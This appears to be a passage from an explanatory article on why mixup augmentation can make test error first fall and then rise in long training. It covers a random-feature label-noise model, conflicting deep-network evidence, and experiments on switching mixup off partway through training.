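### A model with a clean part and a noisy part

To explain the U-shape, Liu and colleagues analysed a random-feature model, which computes fixed features from each input and learns only their weights, here with squared loss. They split each blended label into the true function's value at the blended input and an error. For x², for example, the error is λ(1 − λ)(x − x′)². It is never negative, so averaging over more blends doesn't remove it.

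Gradient descent then has an exact solution. Along each independent direction of the weights, with learning rate η and a constant μ that measures how strongly the blends vary in that direction, the weight at time t is

θ(t) = θ* + (θ(0) − θ*)e^(−ημt) + (1 − e^(−ημt))θ_noise.

Here θ* is the weight that best fits the true values, and θ_noise is the shift caused by the labelling errors. The second term fades with time as the model learns the clean pattern. The third starts at zero and grows until the noise has had its full effect.

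From this they derived an upper bound on the test error. Apart from constants, each direction contributes

a·e^(−2ημt) + b(1 − e^(−ημt))²,

where a reflects how much there is to learn and b the amount of noise. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this falls from 1 to 0.33 and then climbs back to 0.5. The minimum comes at t = log(1 + a/b)/(ημ), so more noise brings an earlier turning point. The noise also does the most damage in directions with a small μ, where b is largest and the effect builds up slowly. That would explain why it appears late.

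However, a U-shaped upper bound doesn't guarantee a U-shaped error. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and its correct value is 1. If the noise shifts the endpoint to 1.5, the weight passes through 1, so its error falls and then rises. If the noise shifts the endpoint to 0.5, the error only falls, from 1 to 0.5. The bound has the same shape in both cases because it doesn't depend on the direction of the shift.

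A small simulation did produce the U-shape. A random network labelled 20 inputs with ten features each, and a second network with 100 hidden units trained only its output layer on these examples. With mixup, its test error fell and then rose, while with ERM it levelled off. The rise began earlier when λ was fixed at one half, which gives the most noise. Mixup still outperformed ERM.

### Does the model apply to deep networks?

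The biggest omission is that real networks learn their own features, which can change the outcome. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Models with fixed features, and small or shallow networks, got worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they fitted the car labels. Large, deep convolutional networks barely got worse, even after fitting all the car labels.

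They also proved that a model with fixed features can avoid the decline. In their setting, the outcome depends on the balance between the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that fits individual labels. With a suitable balance, test error falls until the model fits the noisy training set perfectly. So label noise alone doesn't always produce a U-shaped curve, even in models much like the one Liu and colleagues used.

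This is a serious objection to the theory, but Liu and colleagues did measure the decline in deep networks. Some results from deep networks also conflict with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's findings. In the original mixup experiments, ERM's test error rose late in training even with only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised. Mixup's errors also differ from random ones, since they depend systematically on the two inputs and the network keeps receiving new blends.

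Better evidence for the label-noise explanation comes from distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on blended images, with λ drawn uniformly. They replaced the blended labels with the large network's predictions for each blend. On small datasets, one with only 1,020 training images, they saw no overfitting even after a million epochs. They also saw none in their long ImageNet runs.

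Very long training on blended images is therefore not harmful in itself, so the labels are a more likely cause of the overfitting. On ImageNet, the small network did start to overfit after 600 epochs when the large one had labelled each image only once, in advance, so that the labels no longer matched the exact crop. The comparison with ordinary mixup is still indirect, because the large network had learned from a much bigger dataset and its labels contained extra information as well as avoiding mixup's errors. A direct test would train the same network on the same blends for equally long, once with mixup's labels and once with the large network's.

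### Switching mixup off partway

If mixup helps early in training and does damage later, switching back to unblended images partway through should keep the benefit and avoid the damage. Liu and colleagues found that a well-timed switch did prevent the decline on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Switching too early could lose some of mixup's benefit, and when the switch came late, the network had already fitted some of the wrong labels.

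The gradient fell to zero almost immediately after the switch to ERM, which suggests that the network had already fitted the original images. In these runs, switching may therefore work largely by stopping the network from changing further.

*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* gives a different reason for switching early from mixup to ordinary training. According to its theory, ordinary training doesn't erase the rare features that mixup helped a network learn, and it strengthens the common ones. In 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 without other augmentation or weight decay, a ResNet-18 that switched at epoch 125 was substantially more accurate than one that used mixup throughout. With cropping, mirroring and weight decay, switching at epoch 150 beat full mixup for all four architectures tested. The gain was largest for LeNet and VGG16, which have less capacity than the two ResNets.

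Those smaller gains are hard to attribute to overfitting, because a network with little capacity should fit the blends less closely than a larger one. It may instead need the last epochs to fit the original images properly.

Yu, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Mixup Without Hesitation*, compared the two halves of training directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs at α = 1:

| When training used mixup | Test accuracy |
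|---|---|
| Never | 74.20% |
| Throughout | 75.25% |
| First half only | 75.87% |
| Second half only | 72.50% |

Using mixup only in the second half of training was worse than not using it, which supports the view that its benefit comes early. But adding 25 ordinary epochs after a 200-epoch mixup run slightly lowered accuracy, from 95.46 to 95.30 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 60.73 to 60.21 per cent on TinyImageNet. This agrees with the finding that the switch to ordinary training can come too late, though differences this small could be due to chance.

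The first epochs seem to matter less. In *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs. Leaving mixup out of the first 15 and then phasing it in raised accuracy from 79.87 to 80.18 per cent, averaged over 11 runs each. Leaving it out of the first 25 lowered accuracy to 76.89 per cent, but leaving it out of the first 45 lowered it only to 79.22. Unstable training may explain why the longer delay did less harm, since the researchers found that introducing mixup abruptly could make gradients explode. Pausing mixup for 20 epochs later in training made almost no difference.

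### Why longer training helped on ImageNet

In the original ImageNet experiments, mixup helped more in longer runs, which seems to conflict with the idea that long training overfits to the mixed examples. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues reported.

| Network | 90 epochs, ERM → mixup | 200 epochs, ERM → mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 → 23.3 | 23.6 → 22.1 |
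| ResNet-101 | 22.1 → 21.5 | 22.0 → 20.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.2 → 20.7 | 21.3 → 20.1 |

ERM did not improve with the extra epochs, but every mixup network did. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results are compatible if the ImageNet runs ended while the U-shaped curve was still falling. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and these runs used random cropping and mirroring, so they had everything that delayed the decline in performance on CIFAR-10. The blending was also weaker, with α at 0.2 for the two ResNets, so the blended labels contained less noise.

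The switching experiments on ImageNet fit this account. Yu and colleagues used mixup for the first 60 per cent of training and then gradually replaced it with ordinary training. With a ResNet-50 at α = 0.5, this raised accuracy from 76.2 to 76.9 per cent in a 100-epoch run, but only from 77.84 to 77.89 per cent in a 200-epoch run. If the network had been overfitting to the blends, switching should have helped more in the 200-epoch run. It seems that 100 epochs were too few to learn from the blends, and the ordinary images at the end partly made up for that. Liu and colleagues didn't include ImageNet in their long runs, so we don't know when the decline would begin there.

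When some of the original labels are wrong, ERM overfits in long training too. In a pilot study on CIFAR-10 with 25 per cent label noise, *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* found that mixup with α = 1 had a lower test error than ERM by 1.8 points after 60 epochs, 5.9 after 120 and 7.2 after 180. The difference was only 1.9 points when validation data determined the length of each run. Most of mixup's apparent gain in the long runs therefore came from training ERM past its best point, so a comparison at one fixed length can greatly overstate how much mixup helps against wrong labels.
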